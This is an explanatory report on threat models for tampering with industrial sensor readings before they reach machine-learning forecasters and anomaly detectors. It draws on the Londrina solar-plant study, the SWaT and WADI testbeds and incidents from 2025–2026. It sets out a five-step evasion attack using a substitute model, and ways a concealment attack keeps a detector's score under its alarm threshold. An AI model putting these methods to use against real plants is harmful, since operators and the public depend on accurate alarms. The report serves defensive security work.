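# Threat models for attacks that tamper with industrial sensor data before it reaches a machine-learning model

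## Industrial sensing, the models it feeds and the steps of an attack

Factories, power plants and water utilities use sensors to measure temperatures, flows, pressures and electrical output, and other machines act on the readings. Those machines used to be in the same plant, on networks with no outside connection. Many plants now also send their readings to a cloud service, where machine-learning models use them to produce forecasts, maintenance schedules and alarms. The accuracy of these outputs depends on the readings, so an attacker can make a model fail by changing the readings before they reach it, without tampering with the model itself.

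Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment. The Industrial Internet of Things (IIoT) consists of the networked sensors, controllers and gateways in industrial plants that send data to other systems, often in the cloud. A common source for these terms is the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST began revising the guide in January 2026 with a *Pre-Draft Call for Comments*.

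### From the sensor to the model

A temperature sensor on a pump bearing sends its readings to a controller, typically a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps and motors. The PLC compares each reading with a target and adjusts the equipment. NIST calls this arrangement a control loop. It runs continuously, without needing the internet or a machine-learning model, in cycles that last from milliseconds to minutes.

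The reading then goes up a level to the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which gathers readings from many controllers, shows them to operators and raises alarms. Alongside it, the plant runs a historian, a database that stores past readings. Anyone training a model needs the months or years of data that the historian holds.

Readings often leave the plant through a gateway. *Threat Analysis of Industrial Internet of Things Devices* (2024) explains that this is because industrial devices are often more than ten years old and were not designed to send data to a cloud. A gateway collects readings from several devices over older industrial protocols and forwards them. It has a stronger processor than a field device and often runs a Linux-based operating system, so attacking it is much more like attacking an ordinary computer.

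Some sites do without one. The same paper describes a small, remote hydroelectric plant whose valves each connect over the mobile network to both the operator's cloud and the manufacturer's update service. At the other extreme, large factories move the entire SCADA system into the cloud.

The gateway sends the data over a network, which may be the company's own, a private connection over the public internet, or a 4G or 5G link. A platform in a data centre or in the cloud then stores and analyses the data, and the model takes its input from that store. The data path is the whole chain of devices, links, stores and programs between the physical process and the model. A trust boundary is any point on that path where data passes from one party's or system's control to another's, such as the handover from a plant's gateway to a vendor's cloud.

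Models run at several points along this chain. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, sorts industrial uses of AI by their level in the plant. Some modern PLCs run small, pre-trained models. Higher up, some models check SCADA data for early signs of equipment trouble, and others use data from the historian to plan maintenance. Large language models mostly run in the business network. The farther a model is from the sensor, the more equipment it depends on, from a short stretch of wiring for a model inside a PLC to everything between the bearing and the data centre for a model in the cloud.

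### What a wrong output causes

Three kinds of model matter here, and they fail in different ways.

A forecasting model predicts the future values of some quantity from its past values. In symbols, it is a function f such that

x̂(t+h) = f( x(t−i+1), …, x(t−1), x(t) ),

where x(t) is the latest reading, i is the number of past readings the model takes in (its input window) and h is how many steps ahead it predicts. Santana, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Examples in Regression Tasks*, studied such a model for solar power. Grid operators use forecasts of this sort to coordinate several plants so that together they meet demand. If the forecast is too high, the operator counts on power that never arrives. If it is too low, the operator arranges for power that nobody needed. Good forecasts also spare plant managers penalties, and bad ones presumably bring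 them back.

Models of remaining useful life estimate how long a machine will run before it fails. Maintenance staff use the estimate to decide when to repair or replace a part. Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli (2023) warn in *DODEM* that an attack on these models can lead to wrong maintenance decisions and so to failures that nobody detects in time. This can happen when the estimate is too long, whereas an estimate that is too short wastes money. In a fictional example from CISA, a company wants 30 days' warning of generator failures, and the recorded risk is that staff replace equipment too early.

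An anomaly detection model learns what normal operation looks like and raises an alarm when it detects a departure, rather than outputting a quantity. False alarms can cause needless downtime, and CISA adds that they distract operators and add to their workload, which can lead to more human error. A missed alarm may be worse, because operators who have come to rely on the model can overlook a safety problem it failed to flag.

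People were sending false readings to plant operators' screens, or worrying about it, before any of these models existed. NIST's list of incidents a plant may face includes inaccurate information sent either to hide unauthorised changes or to provoke operators into harmful actions. *Threat Analysis of Industrial Internet of Things Devices* gives the example of abnormally high temperature values that trigger an emergency stop. Replacing true readings with chosen false ones is generally called false data injection. When readings feed a machine-learning model, an attacker can also calculate a perturbation, a deliberate and usually small change to the model's input that a person looking at the same numbers might overlook but that greatly changes the model's output.

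### The solar plant at Londrina

Santana and colleagues used data from a solar plant on the campus of the State University of Londrina, in Brazil. It is a convenient running example because the data takes a short path to a simple model. The plant began operating in November 2019 and has 1,020 panels. Sensors record its power output every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, and send the readings over a wireless network and the internet to a private cloud that the plant's vendor maintains. The university's readings are therefore stored on another organisation's computers before they are used for forecasting. Staff also retrieve the data from this cloud to operate and control the plant.

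The models forecast from past output alone. They take in no weather measurements, so their input contains nothing else against which to check a false output figure. The researchers trained them on readings from December 2019 to June 2020, about 20,000 if none are missing, and tested them on readings from July and August.

Readings from this plant are irregular even without tampering. Cloud and rain pull them far from their sunny-day values, and leaves from nearby trees collect on the panels. A forecaster has to tolerate this irregularity, and Santana and colleagues note that tampering at randomly chosen moments could be mistaken for it.

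The Londrina plant is also small. Its stated capacity of 489.6 megawatt-hours a year averages about 56 kilowatts around the clock. Bad forecasts could lead to the large-scale failures the paper warns of only if they affected a much larger plant, or many plants at once.

### The sequence of the attack

Santana and colleagues break an attack on a forecasting model into steps, which come in this order:

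1. The attacker finds a weakness that gives access to the data on which the plant trained its model.
2. With that data the attacker trains a substitute model, which stands in for the real one.
3. Using the substitute, the attacker works out a perturbation that increases the forecast error.
4. The attacker finds a breach somewhere on the data path that allows tampering with live readings.
5. The attacker adds the perturbation to those readings, and the real model produces a wrong forecast.

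The attacker uses a substitute model because they do not have the plant's own. The attack works only if a perturbation made for the substitute also causes errors in the plant's model, a tendency researchers call transferability. This is common enough to be a concern but not guaranteed in any given case.

The sequence contains two break-ins. In the first, the attacker only needs to read stored data, perhaps once. The attacker must later reach the live stream and change it without anyone noticing. The work in between can happen on the attacker's own computer, where the plant's defenders can't observe it.

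Santana and colleagues assumed that both break-ins had succeeded rather than carrying them out. They added perturbations to recorded readings from the plant and found that forecast errors rose several-fold. The experiment is therefore evidence about what happens after an attacker gains access, not about how hard it is to gain access. Gungor and colleagues describe much the same workflow for factory sensors.

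Three things an attacker might do with data are easy to run together, and the difference decides which safeguard is relevant.

Reading the training data changes nothing in the plant or the model's forecasts, but the attacker can use the data to build something harmful. Changing the training data is called poisoning. The plant then trains its model on false examples, so the model itself is wrong. Changing the live inputs of a model already in use is called evasion. The model stays intact but gives wrong answers because its inputs are false. Santana and colleagues call evasion an exploratory attack, but *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, also uses the terms evasion and poisoning. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on predictive models.

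The Londrina attacker reads training data and changes live inputs but never alters the training data. However, if a plant stores its live readings and later retrains on them, a false reading used for evasion could also poison the training data, whether or not the attacker intended it.

The opening step also targets confidentiality, which industrial security tends to protect least by design. NIST observes that plants usually rank integrity and availability above confidentiality, with safety above all three. This ranking makes sense for a pump, because a stranger who learns its temperature does far less damage than one who changes it. The ranking is harder to justify when attackers can use stored temperatures to prepare an attack. CISA also notes that gathering operational data in one place creates a risk, because attackers can use the data to aim at a more specific engineering effect.

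A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows, can read and can change. In the Londrina study, the attacker has a large part of the training data and can alter live inputs, but knows nothing about the plant's forecasting model.

Defence in depth means using several different safeguards so that if one fails, another can still protect the system. NIST recommends it for OT generally, with measures that include separate networks, separate passwords and locks on doors.

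Santana and colleagues argue that because the attack requires breaking into multiple systems, a plant needs multiple defences, and that a check that examines inputs just before they reach the model may still protect it when the others have failed. A perfect safeguard at any one step would stop an attack that needs every step, but no plant has one, so it needs several. Gungor and colleagues also recommend a last check, but they cite Santana and colleagues for it, so their paper is not independent support. The check that Santana and colleagues built for the plant is a detector trained only on legitimate data.

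### The test data

Other researchers need the university's permission to use the Londrina readings. Much of the work on attacks and detectors uses three other collections.

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a small working water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD). According to SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, it opened in March 2015 and purifies about 19 litres a minute in six stages, from raw-water storage through chemical treatment and filtration to reverse osmosis and a final cleaning stage. Like a full-scale plant, it has PLCs, a SCADA workstation and a historian. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes how the researchers ran the plant continuously for 11 days and logged 51 sensors and actuators (the pumps, valves and other devices that act on the water) every second.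 They ran it without attacks for seven days and attacked it during the other four.

In one of those attacks, the researchers falsified a tank's level reading for about seven minutes so that the tank appeared too full. The PLC responded as it would to a real surplus and ran a pump to draw water off, while the true level sank below the low mark. Given enough time, the tank would have run dry and the pumps could have suffered damage. The attack deceived a controller that followed fixed rules. Neither this attack nor any other in the collection used a perturbation calculated against a learned model. The collection contains plain false data injection and similar interference, which makes it good material for testing anomaly detectors.

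Goh and colleagues count 36 attacks in the SWaT dataset, while SUTD's page for it lists 41, so two studies that report results on SWaT may not be counting the same attacks. The recording also began with empty tanks, and the levels took five to six hours to settle. SUTD later issued a version without the first 30 minutes, but it would still include most of the filling, so a detector trained on it learns the plant's startup as normal operation.

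WADI (Water Distribution) is SWaT's companion testbed. SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* describes a three-stage network of supply tanks, raised reservoirs and six consumer tanks. The network can take in SWaT's treated water, so researchers can follow an attack from one plant into the other. WADI's main dataset covers 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 attacks in total, recorded from 123 sensors and actuators. In 2019 SUTD removed readings from periods when the plant was unstable and corrected the dates in the list of attacks, so earlier results are based on somewhat different data.

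C-MAPSS, the usual test for models that predict remaining useful life, uses simulated data and no physical plant. NASA's *Simulating Degradation Data for Prognostic Algorithm Development* describes the simulator, which models a large commercial turbofan engine. The dataset, *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data*, follows engines that start out healthy, with some ordinary wear, and then develop a fault. Each row holds an engine's number, the operating cycle, three settings and 21 sensor readings. In the 708 training histories, the fault grows until the engine fails. The 708 test histories end some time before failure, and the model has to predict how many cycles remain. The four subsets range from one operating condition and one type of fault to six conditions and two types.

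The simulated engine data contains no attacks, so researchers add perturbations to the finished recordings, as Santana and colleagues did with the Londrina data. Such an experiment can measure how far a prediction moves, but not how the physical process responds to a false reading, as when a SWaT controller acted on a false tank level and the actual water level began to fall.

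## Mapping the data path and where intruders have entered

Identifying where an attacker might read a plant's training data or change its live readings requires a written record of where those readings go. An ordinary network diagram isn't enough, because it shows how machines are connected, and a reading may pass through several programs and data stores on a single machine.

### How to draw the map

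The data path is easiest to map backwards from the model's input to the sensor, because mapping forwards soon leads down branches, such as those to billing or the control-room screens, that never reach the model. Each step back crosses a hop, which is any device, link, store or program that holds a reading or passes it on. Occasional hops count too, such as a spreadsheet that an engineer exports once a year for retraining, or a backup mobile connection that carries data only when the main line fails.

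Each hop then needs four answers:

1. Who can read the data here, including suppliers and contractors?
2. Who can change it? Administrators can, and so can update services and often anyone who can touch the device.
3. What authenticates the data, so that the next hop can tell a real reading from a false one?
4. What log would show a change, and on which machine does that log sit?

Data is often not authenticated near the sensor. According to *Threat Analysis of Industrial Internet of Things Devices*, most industrial protocols do not support authentication and many do not encrypt their traffic, so an intruder can pose as a device and send false values to a controller or a cloud service. Encryption further along the data path does not fix this, because it protects a reading from being changed only between the two ends of the encrypted link. A value that was already false when it entered the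 link will arrive unchanged.

Many devices record who logged in but not which values changed, and an intruder who controls a device can usually delete its logs. A log is worth marking on the map if it is stored on a separate machine with a different password.

Readings reach a model by two routes, which need separate diagrams. The live path carries current readings to the model in use. The training path carries old readings from an archive to wherever the plant trains the model, which may be a consultant's laptop. Read access anywhere on the training path is enough for the attacker's first step, and write access there allows poisoning. Evasion requires write access on the live path. A data store that appears in both diagrams is worth marking, because one break-in there may give an attacker access that would otherwise require two break-ins.

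### The Purdue levels and the link that skips them

Engineers often describe a plant's networks with the Purdue model, which CISA calls a widely accepted framework even now. It sorts equipment into numbered levels, starting from the physical process:

- Level 0: sensors, actuators and other field devices
- Level 1: PLCs and other local controllers
- Level 2: SCADA systems and operator screens for one process or line
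- Level 3: site-wide systems, including the historian
- Levels 4 and 5: the company's business networks

The levels help security because a plant can put a barrier between each one and the next. *Threat Analysis of Industrial Internet of Things Devices* describes how an outsider must compromise the office network, then get malware into the OT network, and only then get code onto the PLCs. A sensor reading travels the opposite way, up through the levels, and each level it crosses adds at least one hop to the map.

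If a valve or meter at level 0 of the Purdue model has its own mobile connection to the cloud, its readings leave the site without passing through the levels above. The model has no level for the outside cloud that receives them. Layering puts the most protection around the lowest level, but IIoT devices need that level to reach the internet, and this conflict is hard to resolve through design.

Such links also tend to carry traffic down to the equipment. At the small hydroelectric plant in the same paper, the operator's cloud both monitors and controls the valves, and the manufacturer's cloud installs new firmware on them. Both clouds therefore belong in the map's column for who can change the data, even if everyone at the plant thinks of them only as places to read it.

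### The map for Londrina

The solar plant at Londrina has a direct link of this kind. The table shows its data path as Santana and colleagues describe it. An "A" marks anything assumed because their paper does not state it.

| Hop | Path | Who can read | Who can change | What authenticates the data | What log would show a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-output sensors | Live; training once stored | A: plant staff and the vendor's technicians | A: anyone who can reach the device or its settings | A: nothing | A: none |
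| Wireless network at the plant | Live; training once stored | A: any device on the network | A: any device on the network, if traffic is unencrypted | A: the network password only | A: a list of connected devices, without values |
| Internet connection to the cloud | Live; training once stored | A: nobody outside, if the link is encrypted | A: nobody outside, if the link is encrypted | A: encryption between the two ends | A: connection records |
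| Vendor's private cloud | **Both** | The vendor, which maintains it, and those who use the data for operation and control | A: the vendor's administrators and any program with write permission | A: account passwords | A: an access log that the vendor keeps |
| Researchers' copy of past readings | Training | The researchers, who got it from the university's administration, and others with permission | A: the researchers | A: nothing | A: none, though a comparison with the cloud's records would reveal a change |
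| Forecasting program and its input windows | Live | A: whoever runs the program | A: whoever runs the program | A: nothing | A: none |

Nearly every entry about authentication and logs is an assumption. That is acceptable in a paper about forecasting and detection, but a plant operator with a table like this would need to check these assumptions, mostly by asking the vendor.

The vendor's cloud is the most worrying point on the data path. It stores past readings and relays current ones, so an intruder with read and write permission there could collect the training data and later alter the live data without breaking in anywhere else. An intruder on the plant's wireless network would instead have to listen for seven months to gather as much data as the researchers used for training.

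Santana and colleagues assume that malware or a rogue device could sit anywhere from the plant to the cloud servers. Recorded incidents give some idea of which of those places intruders actually reach.

### Changed settings on refrigerators

Over one night in October 2026, intruders forced refrigerators and freezers at about 700 of France's 10,000 supermarkets into defrost mode. *Hackers overheated freezers at 700 French supermarkets* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that some units reached 50°C, that stores threw out fresh and frozen food, and that several stores reported fires. *Supermarket Refrigeration Attack Widens to Copeland, Dixell Controllers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the attack hit more than one make of controller and that no group had claimed it by mid-October.

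Another wave followed at the start of November, when intruders shut down or reprogrammed equipment in at least 115 supermarkets across Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Luxembourg, Ireland, Romania and Estonia, according to Canelakes. *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* (Coker, 2026), an early report, lists nine countries, omitting Romania but including Finland, Italy and Portugal. The later count is probably better, but neither looks final. In the United States, the Pentagon is treating earlier refrigeration failures at military shops as a suspected hack, though nobody has publicly connected them to the European attacks.

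Intruders who targeted refrigeration controllers could reach them directly, without first passing through the network levels above. *US agencies warn hackers target refrigeration controllers* (IntelFusions, 2026) summarises a fact sheet that five US agencies, including CISA and the FBI, published on 5 November. The fact sheet describes attackers remotely changing the settings of controllers that are out of date or open to the internet. A manufacturer told reporters that most of the affected equipment was too old to receive security updates, and that the systems hit in the Netherlands still had their default passwords.

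Canelakes does not say what first raised the alarm in France. It was probably warm cabinets and thawed food, and by then much of the stock was lost. On the same night as the November supermarket attacks, intruders also reached cold rooms at three sites of the French national blood service. Someone noticed the temperature changes quickly, and the service says it lost no blood products.

These attacks changed operating modes and set-points, the target values that controllers try to hold. The supermarket cabinets really did get warm, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the temperature readings were false. A model monitoring those readings would therefore have received true data that warranted an alarm. Someone who tampers with a model's input instead leaves the equipment alone and changes the numbers that describe it, so the forecast or alarm is wrong even though the process is, at first,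 running normally.

An intruder who can change a controller's settings may also be able to interfere with the readings it sends on. The US fact sheet lists a milder form of this interference among the possible effects, in which operators can no longer see current temperatures. A model's data would then have a gap, which is much easier to notice than a plausible false number.

### False readings in real plants

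Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's nuclear programme and came to light in 2010, is the classic case of falsified readings. Analysts found that it recorded readings from normal operation and replayed them to the monitoring systems while it drove centrifuges outside their normal range, so the plant looked healthy to the people watching. *Threat Analysis of Industrial Internet of Things Devices* lists Stuxnet among attacks that observers suspect foreign governments of supporting, and adds that such a complex attack was possible only at high expense.

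Stuxnet shows that an attacker can take over the live data path inside a working plant and keep sending false readings along it. It replayed old recordings to deceive people and conventional monitoring, but an attacker who wants to mislead a learned model with a perturbation has to calculate new values.

Falsifying a display no longer seems to require an effort on that scale. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with six other US agencies in April and updated in July, describes attacks on PLCs that organisations had left connected to the internet. The intruders interfered with the controllers' program files and manipulated the data on operator screens and SCADA displays. The attacks affected several sectors of US infrastructure, but the advisory reports operational disruption and financial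 loss in only "a few cases".

That is government confirmation that intruders have recently falsified what operators see. Whether any of the false values also reached a historian or a model depends on where in the data path the change happened. A value changed inside the PLC reaches everything downstream, but if the change affects only the screen, a model that takes its data from the historian would still get the true reading. A map of the data path shows in advance which systems a change at each point would reach. It also suggests a simple check, which is to compare the screen with the historian and follow up if they disagree about the same sensor.

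The evidence on fuel-tank gauges is less settled. These devices measure how much fuel is in a storage tank and let operators monitor it remotely. Sean Lyngaas of CNN reported in May 2026, from unnamed sources, that intruders had reached gauges that were online without passwords and in some cases had altered the displayed readings, though not the fuel itself. A fact sheet that CISA and seven other agencies issued on 2 June confirms that intruders compromised and modified internet-exposed gauges, but it lists altered tank volumes and disabled alerts only as things that intruders could do. It does not name a culprit, whereas Lyngaas's sources suspected Iran.

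If the CNN account is right, the tank gauges come closer to the Londrina scenario than the refrigerators do, because the readings changed while the fuel in the tanks did not. A company that forecast its fuel deliveries from such readings would have had false inputs, whether or not the intruder knew about the forecast.

### Entry through a supplier or a neighbour

Intruders entered the blood service through a vendor's remote-monitoring software. A defender who had mapped only the service's own equipment would have missed that route. A vendor also holds Londrina's readings, so Londrina has a similar kind of exposure, however good that vendor's security is.

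The best-documented case is in Poland, where an intruder attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms on 29 December 2025. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026 by one of the country's national incident-response teams, found that the intruder entered every site through the same kind of internet-facing device, which served as both firewall and remote-access gateway and accepted logins without a second factor. The intruder then used default passwords to get into much of the equipment inside, and wrecked the controllers that link the farms to the local grid operators. The operators lost contact with the sites and could not control them remotely.

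The farms kept generating electricity throughout the attack. CERT Polska judges that the intruder had enough access to put generation at risk, but that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. The attack destroyed devices along the data path, but the report describes no falsified data. A forecasting model that depended on those controllers would have stopped receiving data, and its operators would soon have noticed.

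CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes an intrusion at a heat and power plant that supplies about 50,000 residents. The intruder reached the plant from one of the wind farms. Both sites had equipment on a private mobile network, a closed network that a grid company uses to communicate with the sites it supervises. The network was configured to let any device contact any other, so the intruder could get from the wind farm to a controller at the heat plant, and from there into the plant's OT network.

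The plant's own map would probably have shown that mobile link as a line to the grid company, but it led to every other site on the same network. CERT Polska asked other organisations with similar arrangements and found that the configuration was common in Poland. It advises plants to treat a private mobile network as untrusted and, where they cannot check its security themselves, to trust it no more than the internet. Such a link therefore belongs on a data-path map as a trust boundary, though many engineers would have drawn it as an ordinary connection.

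The intruder spent a week exploring the heat plant's network before stopping several PLCs on the morning of 29 December. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down, though customers kept their heat and electricity. Maintenance was under way, and the plant's staff assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska investigated it as a possible attack because it knew about the other attacks.

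Investigators then took more than three months to reconstruct what had happened, largely because they lacked logs. The intruder had ruined the controller used to get in and had reset equipment at the wind farm. The plant's staff had reasonably reset the stopped PLCs to get them running again, but this erased the PLCs' records. Investigators still had the mobile operator's logs, records of traffic on the plant's network, and the event history of a wind farm router, which happened to survive the router's reset. Most of the useful evidence came from machines the intruder had not been able to wipe, which is why it helps to ask where each log is stored.

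### How often plants report intrusions

Incident reports describe single cases but do not show how common they are. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training and research organisation, asked 696 practitioners about their industrial systems for its 2026 survey, and 34% reported at least one incident in the previous 12 months. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the previous year's figure as 22%. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) puts the new rate at 1.7 times the old one, but 34% is only about 1.5 times 22%. Either way, the rise is the largest SANS has recorded in a single year.

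The 34% may be too high, because people who have just had an incident may be keener to fill in a survey about incidents. It could also be too low, because only 13% of respondents said they had full visibility of an attack as it moves through their office and industrial systems, so some of those who reported no incident may have missed one.

Detection also became slower. Respondents caught 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the two previous years.

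The survey is only indirect evidence of the threat to models, though. The most common types of incident were ransomware and stolen or shared login credentials, each at 31%. Neither article gives a figure for falsified readings or for attacks on machine-learning models. The share reporting theft of intellectual property rose from 6% to 31% in a year, and a change in who answered, or in how they understood the question, seems as likely an explanation as a fivefold rise in theft. The 34% is better treated as evidence that intruders get into industrial systems often enough for defenders to plan for it than as the probability that someone will tamper with a plant's forecasts.

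### Which steps have happened outside the laboratory

The attacker's first step is to obtain the training data, and the evidence that intruders do this is suggestive. During the Polish campaign, the intruder used stolen passwords to download files and emails from cloud accounts and was particularly interested in SCADA systems and the modernisation of OT networks. At a large heat and power plant attacked on the same day, the theft of sensitive information had begun months earlier. However, CERT Polska does not report that anyone took an archive of sensor readings, which an attacker needs to train a substitute model.

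Gaining write access to live equipment is much better documented. Intruders have done it at supermarkets, power plants and fuel tanks, and in the Stuxnet and US operator display attacks they then falsified the readings. The incidents of 2026 are strong evidence that an attacker could reach the live data path of an ordinary plant.

The steps in between, training a substitute model and using it to calculate a perturbation, appear in these records only as research. None of the incident reports or advisories describes an intruder taking either step, or a calculated perturbation reaching a model in a working plant.

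None of these incidents is a public case of the full sequence, though such a case may still exist. Training the substitute model would leave no trace at the plant, and the visible result would be a run of poor forecasts. Staff at the Polish heat plant attributed a stopped turbine to a contractor's error. Operators could even more easily attribute poor solar forecasts to the weather, and few would call in investigators.

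## Describing the attacker's goal, knowledge and access

A map of the data path shows where an intruder might get in. To test a safeguard, a defender also has to decide what the intruder wants, knows and can access. For example, a claim might be that a detector catches nine in ten attempts by someone who can change four of a plant's 82 sensors, has a month of past data and has never seen the detector. Two testers could use that description to build roughly the same attack, whereas a claim that the detector "resists tampering" is too vague to check.

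### Three goals

An attacker who wants a wrong forecast succeeds when the prediction moves far enough from what the model would have predicted from the true readings. The direction of the error often matters. Pushing tomorrow's solar forecast up is a stricter goal than increasing the error in either direction, and probably a harder one. The plant can run normally during the attack.

In a concealment attack, something is physically wrong and the attacker wants the monitoring system to miss it. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) formalize this goal in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*. The true readings x would set off the alarm, so the attacker looks for a change δ such that the detector classifies x + δ as safe. The change need not be small, because x is already abnormal and only x + δ has to look normal.

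The third goal is to cause so many false alarms that operators stop trusting the system. Here x is normal and the attacker wants the detector to flag x + δ. A single false alarm achieves little, so success depends on when operators stop trusting the alarms, which no formula for δ captures. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) leave this goal out of the threat model in *CITADEL*, a detector of radio jamming in industrial networks. They argue that a cap on the rate of alerts can deal with false alarms, while a missed attack may do irreversible physical damage. They are right about the damage, but a cap can also suppress a real alert, and an attacker who wants to hide a fault could first flood the system with false alarms.

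### What the attacker knows

Erba and colleagues describe knowledge in four parts, a notation they take from earlier work by Biggio and others:

- D, the data on which the defender trained the model
- X, the features, meaning the quantities the model takes as input
- f, the learning algorithm
- w, the parameters that training produced

A white-box attacker knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the model's parameters, written (D, X, f, w). A hat marks partial or approximate knowledge, so D̂ might be three months of a seven-month archive. A black-box attacker has at best a rough idea of each, (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ). Anyone in between is a grey-box attacker, for example someone who knows the features and the algorithm but has to estimate the parameters from similar data.

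Few real intruders would know everything about the system they attack. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case, and Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, say much control research assumes full knowledge for the same reason. A detector that withstands a white-box attacker should also withstand one with the same access and less knowledge, but passing a black-box test doesn't show that it would withstand a better-informed attacker.

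Researchers use the labels inconsistently. For Erba and colleagues, a black-box attacker may have all the training data and read every sensor, and lacks only f and w. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "black-box" for an attacker with minimal knowledge of the system, and treat access to data such as the training data as a grey-box assumption. Santana and colleagues call their attacker at the Londrina solar plant grey-box, but under Erba's labels the same attacker is black-box with limited data. "Black-box" results from different papers may therefore involve quite different attackers, so it is safer to write out all four parts.

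If a plant has a detection layer, the threat model has to describe both the forecaster and the detector, each of which has its own f and w. Erba's four parts concern a detector. Santana's threat model covers what the attacker knows about the forecaster but has no entry for the detector, which matters if the attacker is adaptive (knows the defence and designs around it).

### How many sensors the attacker can reach

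Someone attacking an image classifier can usually alter any pixel. Someone who has broken into one pumping station can alter only that station's readings. Erba and colleagues turn this into a number. If a plant has n sensors and the attacker adds δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ) to their readings, then

‖δ‖₀ ≤ k,

where ‖δ‖₀ counts the entries of δ that are not zero. The attacker can change at most k of the n sensors, and the formula places no limit on how far each one moves. Reading is a separate permission, which gives several kinds of attacker:

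- An unconstrained attacker reads and changes all n, for instance after taking over the SCADA system.
- A partially constrained attacker reads all n but changes only k. This could be someone with a passive tap on the traffic into the SCADA system and control of one substation.
- A fully constrained attacker has broken into one substation, and both reads and changes only its k sensors.
- A data-constrained attacker can reach every sensor but has collected only a limited amount of past data.

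The number k matters because the other n − k sensors still give correct readings. If a tank is draining, a false level reading has to agree with flow meter readings and pump states that the attacker can't change. Erba and colleagues found that replaying old readings increased the number of alarms when the attacker controlled less than 95% of the values.

Which k sensors the attacker controls also matters. Erba and colleagues tested the attacker's best case, in which the attacker picks the most useful sensors, and a case in which the attacker gets only those wired to one compromised controller. Real intruders will mostly face the second case, but the first is still worth testing because a defender can't be sure which controller will be compromised. In both cases the attacker has to compute each false value before the next reading is due. An experiment that alters a finished recording may not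 impose this constraint.

### The scheme from control theory

Control engineers had reached a similar description some years earlier. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, rate an attacker on three scales: prior knowledge of the system, "disclosure resources" (the channels the attacker can read) and "disruption resources" (what the attacker can change or block). An attack is then a rule

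aₜ = g(K, Iₜ),

where K is what the attacker knew beforehand, Iₜ is the data gathered up to time t, and aₜ is the change made at that moment.

Familiar attacks fall at different points on these scales. An eavesdropper only reads data. A denial-of-service attacker only blocks data and needs no knowledge of the plant. A replay attacker reads and changes data but needs no knowledge of the plant either, because recorded readings already look right. The covert attack is at the far end, since it needs a full model of the plant, its controller and its detector, and access to all the sensor and actuator channels. Stuxnet also replayed recordings, but Teixeira and colleagues infer from its complexity that its developers knew a reasonable amount about both the physical and the computer parts of their target.

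This scheme includes the commands sent to pumps and valves, which Erba's does not. Erba and colleagues take the physical disturbance as given and study only how to hide it. Anand and colleagues note that researchers commonly assume an attacker changes either sensors or actuators, but not both, because this simplifies the analysis. That assumption excludes the covert attack, which is provably undetectable if the attacker has full knowledge.

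In control theory, "stealthy" also has a precise meaning. A detector compares the readings with predictions from its own model of the plant, computes a score from the difference, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold τ. A stealthy attacker keeps the score at or below τ. Some researchers allow a score of up to τ + δτ, where δτ expresses how much risk of detection the attacker will accept. Any attacker description could benefit from stating this tolerance, since a saboteur who needs only ten minutes may not care about an alarm raised after that.

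Anand and colleagues assume that an attack is more likely the fewer components an attacker must compromise. Bhattacharjee and Das, in *Building a Unified Data Falsification Threat Landscape for IoT/CPS Applications*, give reasons for caution about small numbers. An intruder who takes over a gateway can alter the readings of every device behind it, so fifty sensors behind one gateway may be easier to falsify than two at separate sites. Inexpensive tools can also make large-scale tampering practical. They cite a case from 2009–10 in which utility insiders and maintenance workers in Puerto Rico used a $400 optical probe to tamper with thousands of smart meters. It is better to count the separate break-ins an attack requires than the sensors it affects, and a map of the data path shows how many break-ins are needed.

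### What each scheme leaves out

NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, is the broadest of the three and covers all machine learning. For predictive models, it classifies attackers by the stage at which they attack (training or deployment), their goal, their knowledge, and which of six capabilities they have. The table compares it with the other schemes.

| What the description records | Erba and colleagues | Teixeira and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
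|---|---|---|---|
| Past data the attacker holds | D | Only recordings from channels the attacker reads | Part of the white-, grey- or black-box label |
| Live readings the attacker can read | Read access to X | Disclosure resources | No entry |
| Live readings the attacker can change | Write access to X, at most k of n | Disruption resources | Testing data control |
| Knowledge of the model or detector | f and w | System knowledge | White-, grey- or black-box label |
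| Knowledge of the physical process | No entry; the attacker learns it from D | System knowledge | No entry |
| Commands the attacker can change | No entry | Disruption resources | No entry |
| Training data the attacker can change | No entry | No entry | Training data control |
| Model or code the attacker can change | No entry | No entry | Model control; source code control |
| Trial inputs | Only on the white-box attacker's own copy | No entry | Query access |

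The sixth NIST capability, "label limit", restricts an attacker's control over the labels of training examples. It is of little relevance to a forecaster like Londrina's, because its labels are the next readings, and anyone who can change the stored readings can change the labels too.

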